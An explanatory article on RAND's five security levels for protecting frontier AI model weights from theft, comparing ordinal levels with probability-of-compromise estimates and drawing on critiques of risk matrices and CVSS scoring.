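# Security levels and probabilistic measures of protection for frontier AI

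## The five security levels and the probability behind them

Security levels for frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, grade how well a model's weights are protected against theft. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each refers to the kind of attacker that a system at that level should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the best-funded operations of the most capable states at SL5. The RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, proposed them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) so that companies and policymakers could discuss security in the same terms. Protection can also be expressed as the probability that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time steals the weights. Each level rests on some assumption about that probability, though RAND never put a figure on it.

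### What model weights are and why developers guard them

CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), describes weights as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent a model's knowledge. Once training ends, the weights are a file, whose size RAND put at terabytes for frontier models in 2024.

A model's weight file costs far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to have a finished model process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief does not need to repeat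 the data collection, research or months of computation that went into the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, notes that a stolen training method is useful only to a group able to train a model with it, while a stolen weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability".

The second reason for guarding weights is control over use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's restrictions and run it unmonitored. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" on openly published models. The same would be true of a stolen closed model, which would probably also be more capable, since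 closed models are on average ahead of open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

RAND counted one leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented case of model theft as of December 2025. Thefts may have gone unreported, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Because of this secrecy, nobody can estimate the chance of theft from a historical record, the way an insurer can for burglary.

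### Five classes of attacker

RAND based its scale on attackers. After interviewing about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The table summarizes RAND's definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
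| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has much less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
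| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

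The titles are only illustrations, and RAND states that the definitions override them. Each definition sets a ceiling, covering operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one it describes. A $3 million operation therefore belongs to OC4, although in dollars it is closer to the ceiling of OC3.

The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so the whole scale spans a factor of a million. RAND calls the classes "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities" and says they do not mark step changes between distinct groups of attackers.

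RAND's single scale also combines money with expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access, so OC3 includes attackers as different as a gang of ten with a million dollars and one disgruntled researcher with almost nothing except a valid login. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap. At the upper end of the scale, an operation's budget understates the resources behind it because, as RAND notes, a state that has already built its tools pays far less to reuse them.

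### Five levels and their hedges

Each security level answers the attacker class of the same number. RAND's wording matters here, so the core of each definition follows verbatim:

- SL1: a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts".
- SL2: a system that "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attackers make a moderate effort or pick no particular target.
- SL3: a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats".
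- SL4: a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions".
- SL5: a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", where the attackers are the institutions with the greatest cyber capability.

"Likely" means that the defence may fail, and "most", which appears in SL2, SL4 and SL5, means that some operations in the class will get through anyway. At SL5 the wording changes from a system that "can likely" stop an attack to one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The first describes the system itself, while the second means only that a reasonable person could defend the claim. RAND had reason to be cautious, since it held in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

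People tend to weaken or drop the hedges when they use the definitions. In conversation, they simply say a system "is SL3". RAND's own chapter on the levels introduces SL5, shortly before formally defining it, as a system that "is protected from" such operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write detailed requirements for the top level, uses the wording "could plausibly thwart", which keeps the doubt but omits the definition's reference to what can be claimed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the 2024 definitions word for word, so the full wording is still in use.

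Such a definition describes an outcome but not how to reach it, so RAND gave each level a benchmark, a list of the measures that experts estimated to be the minimum for that outcome. The lists are cumulative. SL2 includes guarded data centres and hardware keys for login; SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of security; SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight. To place a measure, RAND asked which attack methods it counters and which attacker classes can feasibly use those methods. It then assigned the measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use them, and adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since specified SL3 more exactly, as 262 controls against 31 attack methods of high feasibility. "SL3" can therefore now mean either an outcome (the syndicate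 probably fails) or a checklist, and the claim that the checklist produces the outcome rests on expert judgement.

### The curve behind the label

The five security levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. SL4 is better than SL3, but the scale doesn't show by how much, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show how far apart the runners were.

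The quantity underneath is the probability of compromise, the chance that an attack of stated budget and duration obtains the protected asset. For weights it can be written as a function:

P(b, t) = the chance that a single operation with budget b obtains the weights within time t.

This function treats the target and the attacker's skill and starting access as fixed, so an insider, who starts with a login, needs a separate function. P never falls as b or t grows, because an attacker can always leave money unspent or stop early. For a fixed time, plotting P against the budget gives a probability curve that climbs from near zero towards some ceiling. Where the curve is steep, extra money greatly increases the attacker's chance of success.

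On this picture SL3 comes down to a statement about one point (again leaving the insider aside):

P($1 million, several months) ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is the risk of failure that the word "likely" tolerates. RAND supplied no ε. It did score individual attack methods in bands of 20 percentage points, but those scores concern single methods used against an ordinary technology company, which is a different matter from the chance that a system at a given level loses its weights. One reader may take "likely thwart" to mean better than even odds and another may take it to mean nine times in ten, so ε could be 50% or 10%.

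The word "most" loosens the claim further. If "can likely thwart most standard operations" means 80% confidence that at least 60% of such operations fail, the guaranteed failure rate is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. An SL4 system could then lose its weights to an OC4 operation 52% of the time and still meet the definition. RAND surely intended something stricter, but the text doesn't rule out this reading.

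P never falls as the budget rises, so SL3's cap on P at $1 million also applies to every smaller budget over the same period. The label puts no limit on the risk above $1 million. People often use "SL3" to mean "SL3 and not yet SL4", which also loosely implies that P($10 million, one year) is greater than ε.

### Two systems with one label

An invented example with two systems, A and B, shows how much room that leaves. A $1 million operation lasting several months has a 2% chance of succeeding against A and an 18% chance against B. A $10 million operation lasting a year has a 60% chance of succeeding against A and a 25% chance against B.

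If ε is 20%, both systems meet SL3, because 2% and 18% are under the limit, and both miss SL4, because 60% and 25% are over it. They get the same label, but B is nine times as likely as A to lose its weights to the cheaper operation, and A is more than twice as likely as B to lose its weights to the more expensive one.

Curves of both shapes could easily arise. A might have excellent software security and tight control over its staff's access, but occupy a building not hardened against physical intrusion. Once an attacker can pay for people on the ground, the software security offers little protection. RAND warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. B might give too many employees access, which a competent gang can exploit, but have several independent layers of security behind that access, so that spending a further nine million dollars would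 barely improve an attacker's chance of success.

Which of the two is safer depends on who attacks, so a developer can't choose between them from the label. If a share q of attacks are $10 million operations and the rest are $1 million ones, the average chance of loss per attack is 0.02 + 0.58q for A and 0.18 + 0.07q for B. These are equal at q ≈ 0.31, so a developer should prefer B if it expects more than about three in ten of its attackers to have state-sized budgets, and A if it expects mostly criminals.

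RAND points out that when many operations of one class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for each. If five $1 million operations were independent, the probability that at least one would breach A is 1 − 0.98⁵, just under 10%, and for B it is 1 − 0.82⁵, about 63%. The operations are probably not fully independent, since attacks on the same defenses will tend to fail together. Still, a risk that is tolerable for one attack may not be tolerable for a year of attacks, and the definition of SL3 includes neither a number of attacks nor a time period.

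The result also depends on the unstated ε. If ε were 10%, B would fall below SL3. If it were 30%, B would rise to SL4 while A stayed at the same level. B could therefore be rated below SL3, at SL3 or at SL4 with the same defences, depending on how strictly the reader interprets "likely".

### False precision, in levels and in numbers

The complaint that security levels are falsely precise runs together two objections that need different answers.

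One concerns information lost through the reporting format. Labeling both A and B "SL3" hides the difference between their curves, even if those curves are known perfectly. Better testing would not fix this, but a longer report would, such as one that gave P at three or four budgets.

To say that a system "is SL3" is to claim that a million-dollar operation would probably fail against it, but hardly anyone who says this has measured it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker placed most frontier developers at about the end of SL2 and the beginning of SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said this was a personal estimate that nobody states publicly. Companies' own commitments are also loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's promise of controls "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" and calls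 the qualifier vague. Google DeepMind explains that the phrase refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. Even a developer that had installed all 262 of RAND's controls for SL3 would have shown only that it met the checklist, not whether those controls hold P($1 million, several months) at 3% or at 30%. RAND itself called the task of judging which real systems conform "challenging and even controversial", and did not offer its benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

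Either objection can hold without the other. A scale of twenty grades would lose less information than one of five but could rest on just as little evidence. A laboratory could test a system thoroughly against million-dollar operations and earn the label SL3, yet readers still wouldn't know how well the system withstands ten-million-dollar ones. The objection about evidence seems more serious, because readers can see that a five-point scale is coarse but can't tell from the label "SL3" whether it is based on a test or a guess.

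That objection also applies to the proposed replacement. Suppose a consultant reports that the chance of theft by a million-dollar operation is 4.7%. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point by trial alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 6,900 independent operations and cost nearly $7 billion. In practice, the figure would come from a model based on expert judgement. RAND described its own feasibility scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts had given only ranges or remarks. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about the two state-level classes. On what it takes to reach SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An average of those two positions could be calculated to any number of decimal places, but the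 extra digits would not make it more accurate.

Unlike a label, a number can come with a range, and an honest consultant would give one. But if the range for a million-dollar operation were 1% to 20%, it would include the estimates for both A and B, and the reader could distinguish the two systems at that budget no better than with the label.

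## The case for discrete levels

When RAND proposed its five levels, general cybersecurity frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, has each organisation define its own security requirements. That suits a company that mostly risks its own money, but RAND thought it suited frontier AI less well. Without a common reference, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker, and if a dangerous model is stolen, people outside the company bear much of the harm.

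There is also an economic reason not to let each company define adequate security for itself. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues that AI developers bear only a fraction of the damage a compromise could do, and that a developer that invests heavily in security when its rivals do not will lose ground to them. If he is right, a company that sets its own standard has a motive to choose one that costs little to meet.

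According to RAND, an organisation can comply fully with a very flexible framework and still be insecure, while a very prescriptive framework can lead it to focus on someone else's requirements instead of its own needs. RAND placed its levels closer to the prescriptive end but did not make them a compliance regime.

These arguments support a common standard, but not specifically one based on levels. If every developer reported the probability that a million-dollar operation would obtain its model weights, outsiders could compare developers at least as well as they can with levels.

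### A rule needs a trigger

A rule has to specify the point at which someone must act. Developers' safety policies usually take the form "once a model can do X, its security must reach Y", and RAND proposed its levels as a way to fill in Y. Multiple levels have an advantage over a single pass mark because the required security can rise with the model's capabilities. Governments could also tie rewards to these levels. Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, suggested in *Security* that developers who reach a certain level might get cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. To run such a scheme, an official needs a yes-or-no answer on whether a developer has reached that level.

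But the need for a trigger does not by itself favour levels over probabilities, because a continuous quantity can have a threshold too. Drink-driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol without first sorting drivers into classes. A security rule could likewise require P($1 million, several months) ≤ 5%.

Discrete levels are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a company has installed a control, but no instrument measures P. The drawback is that a rule based on levels enforces the checklist rather than the outcome. RAND had a more modest purpose for its lists, which was to help identify organisations whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level.

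Thresholds also distort incentives near the cutoff. Suppose a government grants cheap power to systems at SL3 and interprets "likely thwart" as a failure rate of at most 20%. A developer that cuts its failure rate from 60% to 25% gets nothing, while one that goes from 21% to 19% gets the full benefit. A threshold on P would have the same problem, although a government that trusted its estimates of P could scale the benefit to the reduction in risk.

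The levels also describe protections but leave others to decide when they are required. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, applies to models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization", so each developer decides when the standard applies to its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise leave organisations to judge which research insights deserve protection. Two developers could therefore adopt the same scale and still disagree about which level a given model needs.

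### Controls that work only together

Many security measures are worth little on their own. For example, an air gap, which completely separates a network from the outside world, loses most of its value if someone forgets to disconnect one cable.

The *SL5 Standard* builds on this idea. A developer trains its models and runs them internally on a network with no external connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't program there interactively. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave, and any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave is in a single building.

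These measures depend on each other. The cap on outgoing data achieves little if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server, and RAND uses such a copy to show how an otherwise comprehensive defence can fail. It calls centralising copies a prerequisite for many other forms of control. A developer with half of the measures may be hardly safer than one with none. If so, protection improves in steps. RAND recommends that organisations generally get the controls of one level working well before they invest in the next.

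Still, even a bundle like this contains settings that vary continuously, and some of them matter a great deal. The *SL5 Standard* asks for a data cap low enough to make theft of the weights "infeasible within acceptable time scales", but leaves both the cap and the time scale open. The arithmetic is simple:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

A one-terabyte file contains 8 × 10¹² bits. If the outgoing channel is capped at one megabit per second, a thief who uses all of it without being noticed needs about 93 days to steal the file. At 100 kilobits per second, the theft takes about two and a half years. The attackers that the standard considers can spend years on one operation, so the first cap would barely delay them and the second might not be enough either. A cap of about 50 kilobits per second would extend the theft to five years. A thief who compressed the file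 would need less time in every case. Two developers could therefore install identical hardware and claim the same control, but set different caps, so that a thief would need ten times as long to steal the file from one as from the other.

Developers can also split up the bundles. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company might reasonably seek level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its research know-how, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The *SL5 Standard* selects a different subset of the US government's rules for secure buildings depending on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research secrets. The engineering gives good grounds for treating isolation as a step, but much weaker grounds for thinking that there are five steps or that the same steps suit every asset.

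### What experts can agree on

Supporters of levels can also argue that experts will endorse a coarse ranking when they would never agree on a probability. The best evidence for this is a remark in RAND's account of its consultations that the experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which measures contributed most to security. Listing the measures for each level requires only the first kind of agreement. Calculating a probability of theft from the controls in place requires estimating how much each control lowers the attacker's chances, and the experts differed on those estimates.

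The experts largely agreed on the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2, but agreed less at higher levels. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what could work at all, and the most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

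The experts also disagreed about limiting the rate of output from systems with access to the weights. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Two years later, the *SL5 Standard* made a physical limit of this kind its last line of defence, meant to hold even if every other mechanism fails. The standard is designed for an isolated network that serves no outside customers, which removes some of the objections about harm to legitimate use. The isolation doesn't settle whether the limit works, and the standard assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave.

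People can agree mainly on the levels that deal with amateurs and criminals, where probabilities would also be easiest to estimate. For state attackers, levels have less of an advantage over probability estimates than their supporters might hope.

Two experts can agree on a label such as "likely" and still disagree about the risk, because the word has no fixed meaning. If each wrote down a number, the developer would at least know there was a disagreement to resolve.

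### Building years ahead of the need

The *SL5 Standard* concentrates on protections that take years to put in place: buildings, hardware, and staff with the right skills and vetting. A chip designer, for example, has to include security features before sending a design for manufacture, because nobody can add them to the silicon afterwards. A developer therefore needs to start work on these protections before it has a model worth a billion-dollar attack.

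The SL5 Task Force therefore wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, without committing them to use it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers should be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo wants the US government to create the same option. He proposes small pilot facilities that would run models but not carry out their main training, followed by full-scale, government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need protection. RAND makes an exception for such cases to its advice to finish one level at a time. It recommends that an organisation that must climb several levels within a few years start the slow measures early, alongside the easier ones.

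People who order concrete and chips years in advance need a specification that doesn't change with every new estimate. If the target were "a 3% chance of theft by a billion-dollar operation", someone would still have to turn it into a building design, and if analysts raised their estimate to 6% halfway through construction, the number alone wouldn't show what to rebuild. The *SL5 Standard* gives specific requirements. Shielded enclosures must reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material lies open in the room, or within 15 if staff have locked it away.

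The strongest practical argument for levels seems to be that construction takes years, and waiting for a trustworthy probability could use up that time. The label "SL5" identifies an attacker to design against and gives companies, chipmakers and officials a shared name to coordinate under, but builders need a list of requirements, which the label alone doesn't provide.

The list isn't fixed yet either. The *SL5 Standard* is at version 0.1 and still leaves open whether the shielding needs the full 100 decibels and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a state, which affects whether a developer can spread one training run over several sites. The attacker changes too. OC5 is defined as having expertise ahead of public knowledge, so the same definition describes a stronger attacker each year.

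### How current documents use levels

Most current rules and guidelines for protecting model weights specify an attacker and list controls. None of those described below sets an acceptable probability of theft.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to define a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who are not states. The code lists objectives and measures, including security testing, but doesn't specify the attackers' budget or time, or a maximum success rate for attacks in testing.

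Developers' own frameworks have been similarly loose. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often defined their risk levels by the attackers to be stopped but had no concrete plans for security measures. In a 2025 review, Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. He wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the attackers in more detail. Their ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop groups ranging from hacktivists to corporate espionage teams, but not states that target the company specifically. However, the policy's list of groups did not include a budget or duration for an attack,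 both of which SL2 specifies.

RAND's levels for algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, keep the five attacker classes, with their budgets and durations. They cover 44 methods of attack and include a benchmark for each level. If an organisation wants to protect a certain insight from a certain class of attacker, the framework sets out the measures that "would likely be required", but attaches no probability to them.

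The *SL5 Standard* is the most detailed of these documents. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. For 43 controls in 10 families, it repeats the catalogue's text and adds its own guidance and settings. It uses the OC5 figures for the attacker's people, time and budget. Its other figures describe the defences, such as background checks every 13 months for the staff closest to the weights. It does not estimate how often the billion-dollar attacker would succeed against a site that met every requirement.

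The standard requires developers to test whether data can be smuggled out of their systems, but it lets them choose how often to test and doesn't specify what result counts as a pass. The developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the buildings. The standard lists as an open question whether that kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

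## What is lost when probabilities become ordinal ratings

Security levels sort a continuous quantity into a few ranks. Risk analysts have long argued about this practice, mostly in connection with the risk matrix, a table for ranking hazards. Its rows are bands of probability or frequency, its columns are bands of severity, and each cell's colour gives a priority, usually green for acceptable, yellow for "reduce if possible" and red for unacceptable. A hazard judged "likely" and "moderate" gets the colour of the cell where those bands meet.

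Military and national standards helped spread risk matrices to fields as different as highway construction and terrorism analysis. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that little research had checked whether the matrices improved decisions. He then worked out mathematically how well a matrix can rank hazards, treating the ranking by quantitative risk (probability multiplied by impact) as correct.

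### Lost distances and reversed ranks

A risk matrix might divide probability and impact, each running from 0 to 1, into three equal bands. A hazard with a probability and impact of 0.35 has a risk (probability times impact) of 0.12. A hazard with 0.65 for both has a risk of 0.42, more than three times as much, but both hazards fall in the middle cell and get the same colour. Cox calls this range compression. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

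A matrix can also put two hazards in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, which uses the matrix from the American military standard MIL-STD-882C. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably happen often enough for the top frequency rating. A one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first fault comes out as a medium risk, while a ten-pound leak is serious enough to make the second a high risk. But the weekly loss from the first fault is

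1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds

against 10 pounds from the second. The matrix gives priority to the smaller loss because its top frequency band treats "five times an hour" and "once a week" as the same.

These errors become systematic when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits probability and impact at 0.5, and rates a hazard low if both are below 0.5, medium if one is above, and high if both are. Suppose also that every hazard's probability and impact add up to 0.8. A hazard with a probability and impact of 0.4 each has a risk of 0.16 and is rated low, while one with a probability of 0.7 and an impact of 0.1 has a risk of 0.07 and is rated medium. Every medium hazard in this set has a lower risk than every low one. Cox describes matrices in this situation as "worse than useless", since a manager who trusts the ratings gets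 all of those comparisons wrong, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right.

### The one consistent colouring

Cox also asked what a matrix would need in order to be reliable at least at the extremes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, explains his three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher quantitative risk than every hazard in a green cell.
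- Betweenness: a hazard whose probability and impact rise gradually can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: hazards of equal risk get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

These conditions rule out almost every design. All hazards with the same risk n lie on the curve probability = n ÷ impact, which slopes downwards, while the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal lines. If a curve passes through the midpoint of a border between a red cell and a green one, part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards are riskier than some red ones. Under weak consistency, red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge. The curve for a very small risk also passes through every cell in the left column and the bottom row, so none of those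 cells can be red.

Cox proved that when all three conditions hold, the whole left column and bottom row must be green. A three-by-three matrix then has only one possible colouring, with red in the top right corner and yellow in the remaining three cells. Matrices in use often break these rules. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum-industry magazine, reports that most of the papers examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

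Even the permitted colouring ranks some hazards in the wrong order. With three equal bands on each axis, a hazard with a probability of 0.3 and the maximum impact of 1 has a risk of 0.3 and is green, while a hazard with a probability and impact of 0.35 has a risk of 0.12 and is yellow. A developer that used this grid for model theft could therefore rate a 30% chance of the worst possible loss as green. The resolution is also poor, because colour shows for certain which of two hazards is riskier only when one is red and the other green. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, this is true of about 12% of pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9).

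### Arithmetic on ranks

Krisper lists 24 problems with ordinal risk assessment, from the choice of factors to the final decision. He concedes that some also affect quantitative methods. For example, an analyst can forget an important factor in either kind of model. Others are specific to ordinal scales, and the most basic is that people do arithmetic with ranks.

Adding and subtracting require a scale with meaningful distances, such as temperature, and multiplying requires one with meaningful ratios, such as weight or probability. Ordinal ranks have neither. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" is obviously meaningless, but it looks reasonable once the ratings are written as numbers.

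The result depends on which numbers someone assigns to the ranks. Suppose one hazard has low probability and medium impact, and another has very low probability and very high impact. If the five ranks from very low to very high are numbered 1 to 5, the first hazard scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the second 1 × 5 = 5. If they are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, another option in Krisper's table of numbering schemes, the first scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the second 1 × 16 = 16. The order of the hazards reverses even though their ratings are the same.

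Engineers base important decisions on ordinal ratings. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weak points in a product, they multiply a severity rank from 1 to 10 by other ranks to get a "risk priority number". In car safety, they add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability to choose an integrity level. Krisper says that moving a borderline case from the top level to the next one down can halve the development effort. Yet the exposure ranks use descriptions such as "a few times a year" and "once a month or more often", which don't specify where one rank ends and the next begins.

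Computer security has a similar rating system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 and helps organisations decide how quickly to fix them. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses labels for a flaw's properties, and a formula converts the labels to fixed weights and combines them by multiplication and addition. The complexity of an attack, for example, can only be "low" (0.77) or "high" (0.44). Suppose anyone can exploit a flaw over a network, without a login or a victim's help, and gain full control of a system. If one assessor rates the attack's complexity as low, the flaw scores 9.8, which is "critical" severity. If another rates it as high, the same flaw scores 8.1, which is "high" severity. Version 4.0, released in 2023, dropped this formula.

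CVSS scores, which are given to one decimal place, are supposed to be the same whether a software vendor or an outside analyst assigns them. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) is, as far as its authors know, the first systematic study of whether common and serious kinds of flaw are rated consistently. Its preparatory work, which included a discussion with three experienced assessors, identified widespread types of flaw where ratings might differ and parts of the CVSS documentation that cause problems. By then CVSS had been in use for about 18 years, so it apparently spread through the industry well before anyone had carefully tested whether two people would give the same flaw the same score.

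### RAND's scores for attack methods

RAND's 2024 study also used ranks, when it estimated which attackers could carry out which attacks. It scored 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker classes. Unlike most ordinal ratings, these scores have stated meanings:

| Score | Chance that the attack method succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
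| 5 | more than 80% |

Because the bands are equally wide, averaging the scores is roughly the same as averaging probabilities, so the objection to arithmetic on ranks applies less here. Averaging can still hide disagreement. If half the experts score a method 1 and the other half score it 5, the average is 3. For example, RAND reports that opinions differed widely on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions.

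More seriously, the bands are coarsest where a defender most needs detail. The probabilities covered by a score of 5 differ by at most a factor of 1.25. A score of 1 covers both 20% and 0.2%, so a developer could make an attack a hundred times less likely to succeed without changing its score. Yet a reduction from 41% to 39% would lower the score by a point.

When RAND assigned countermeasures to security levels, it counted an attack as feasible for a class of attackers only if the attack scored above 1. A score of 1, the lowest band, meant "likely infeasible", but the chance of success could be as high as 20%. Planting an agent among a company's job applicants, for example, scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. By this rule, measures against planted applicants first become necessary at SL4, although an OC3 attacker such as a criminal syndicate might succeed one time in six.

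Several small chances can also add up to a large one. Suppose a syndicate could try five different methods that all score 1. If each has a 15% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 5%, even though the scores are the same.

Each score describes one step of an attack, so it does not follow that SL3 tolerates a 20% chance of theft. RAND counted a method as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. RAND also imagined the victim as an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so most of the methods would probably work less often against a developer with SL3 defences. The scores describe the most capable attacker in each class, and experts added some layers of defence to the lists of measures for reasons other than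 the scores.

On the other hand, RAND thought its assessments might underestimate the threat, since capable states probably have methods that outside experts don't know about. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND flagged seven of the 38 methods, including social engineering (tricking people into helping), as liable to change very rapidly. Even so, the lowest band was so wide that RAND's procedure for deciding which defences a level needs could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 19% chance.

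### From votes to gap scores

RAND's 2026 study of research know-how used a method that is harder to interpret. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether it could be mitigated. The researchers combined these votes and converted them to a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences to get "gap scores", which helped them find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

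A share of votes measures how many experts agree, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose that 20 experts, the number in the study's workshop, each vote "feasible" for any attack they give more than a 50% chance of success. If they all put an attack's chance at 55%, the vote is unanimous and the attack presumably gets the top score. If they all put it at 45%, it gets the bottom score, so a difference of ten percentage points moves the attack across the whole scale. If ten think the attack is almost certain to work and ten think it is almost impossible, it scores in the middle, and a reader would probably take it for a moderate threat.

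Such scores are also hard to compare with each other. An attack's feasibility score reflects how many experts think the attack can work, and its countermeasures' strength score reflects how many think it can be mitigated. If both scores are 4, the shares of votes are equal, but that doesn't imply that the defence will hold. Subtracting one score from the other would also assume that all the steps on both scales are the same size.

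The study's account of its methods gives no formula for the conversion or the comparison. It describes the ratings once as yes-or-no votes and once as scores from 1 to 5, and the appendix it cites for the full results is about compartmentalisation. Outsiders can't check how much the conversion affected the outcome. That effect may be limited, because the researchers revised the levels again after feedback from the participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

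### Twenty attempts

Differences between small probabilities become important when attackers try repeatedly, as in the example of the invented systems A and B over five operations. If each of n independent operations succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to more operations and other values of p.

| Chance per operation | 5 operations | 20 operations | 100 operations |
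|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

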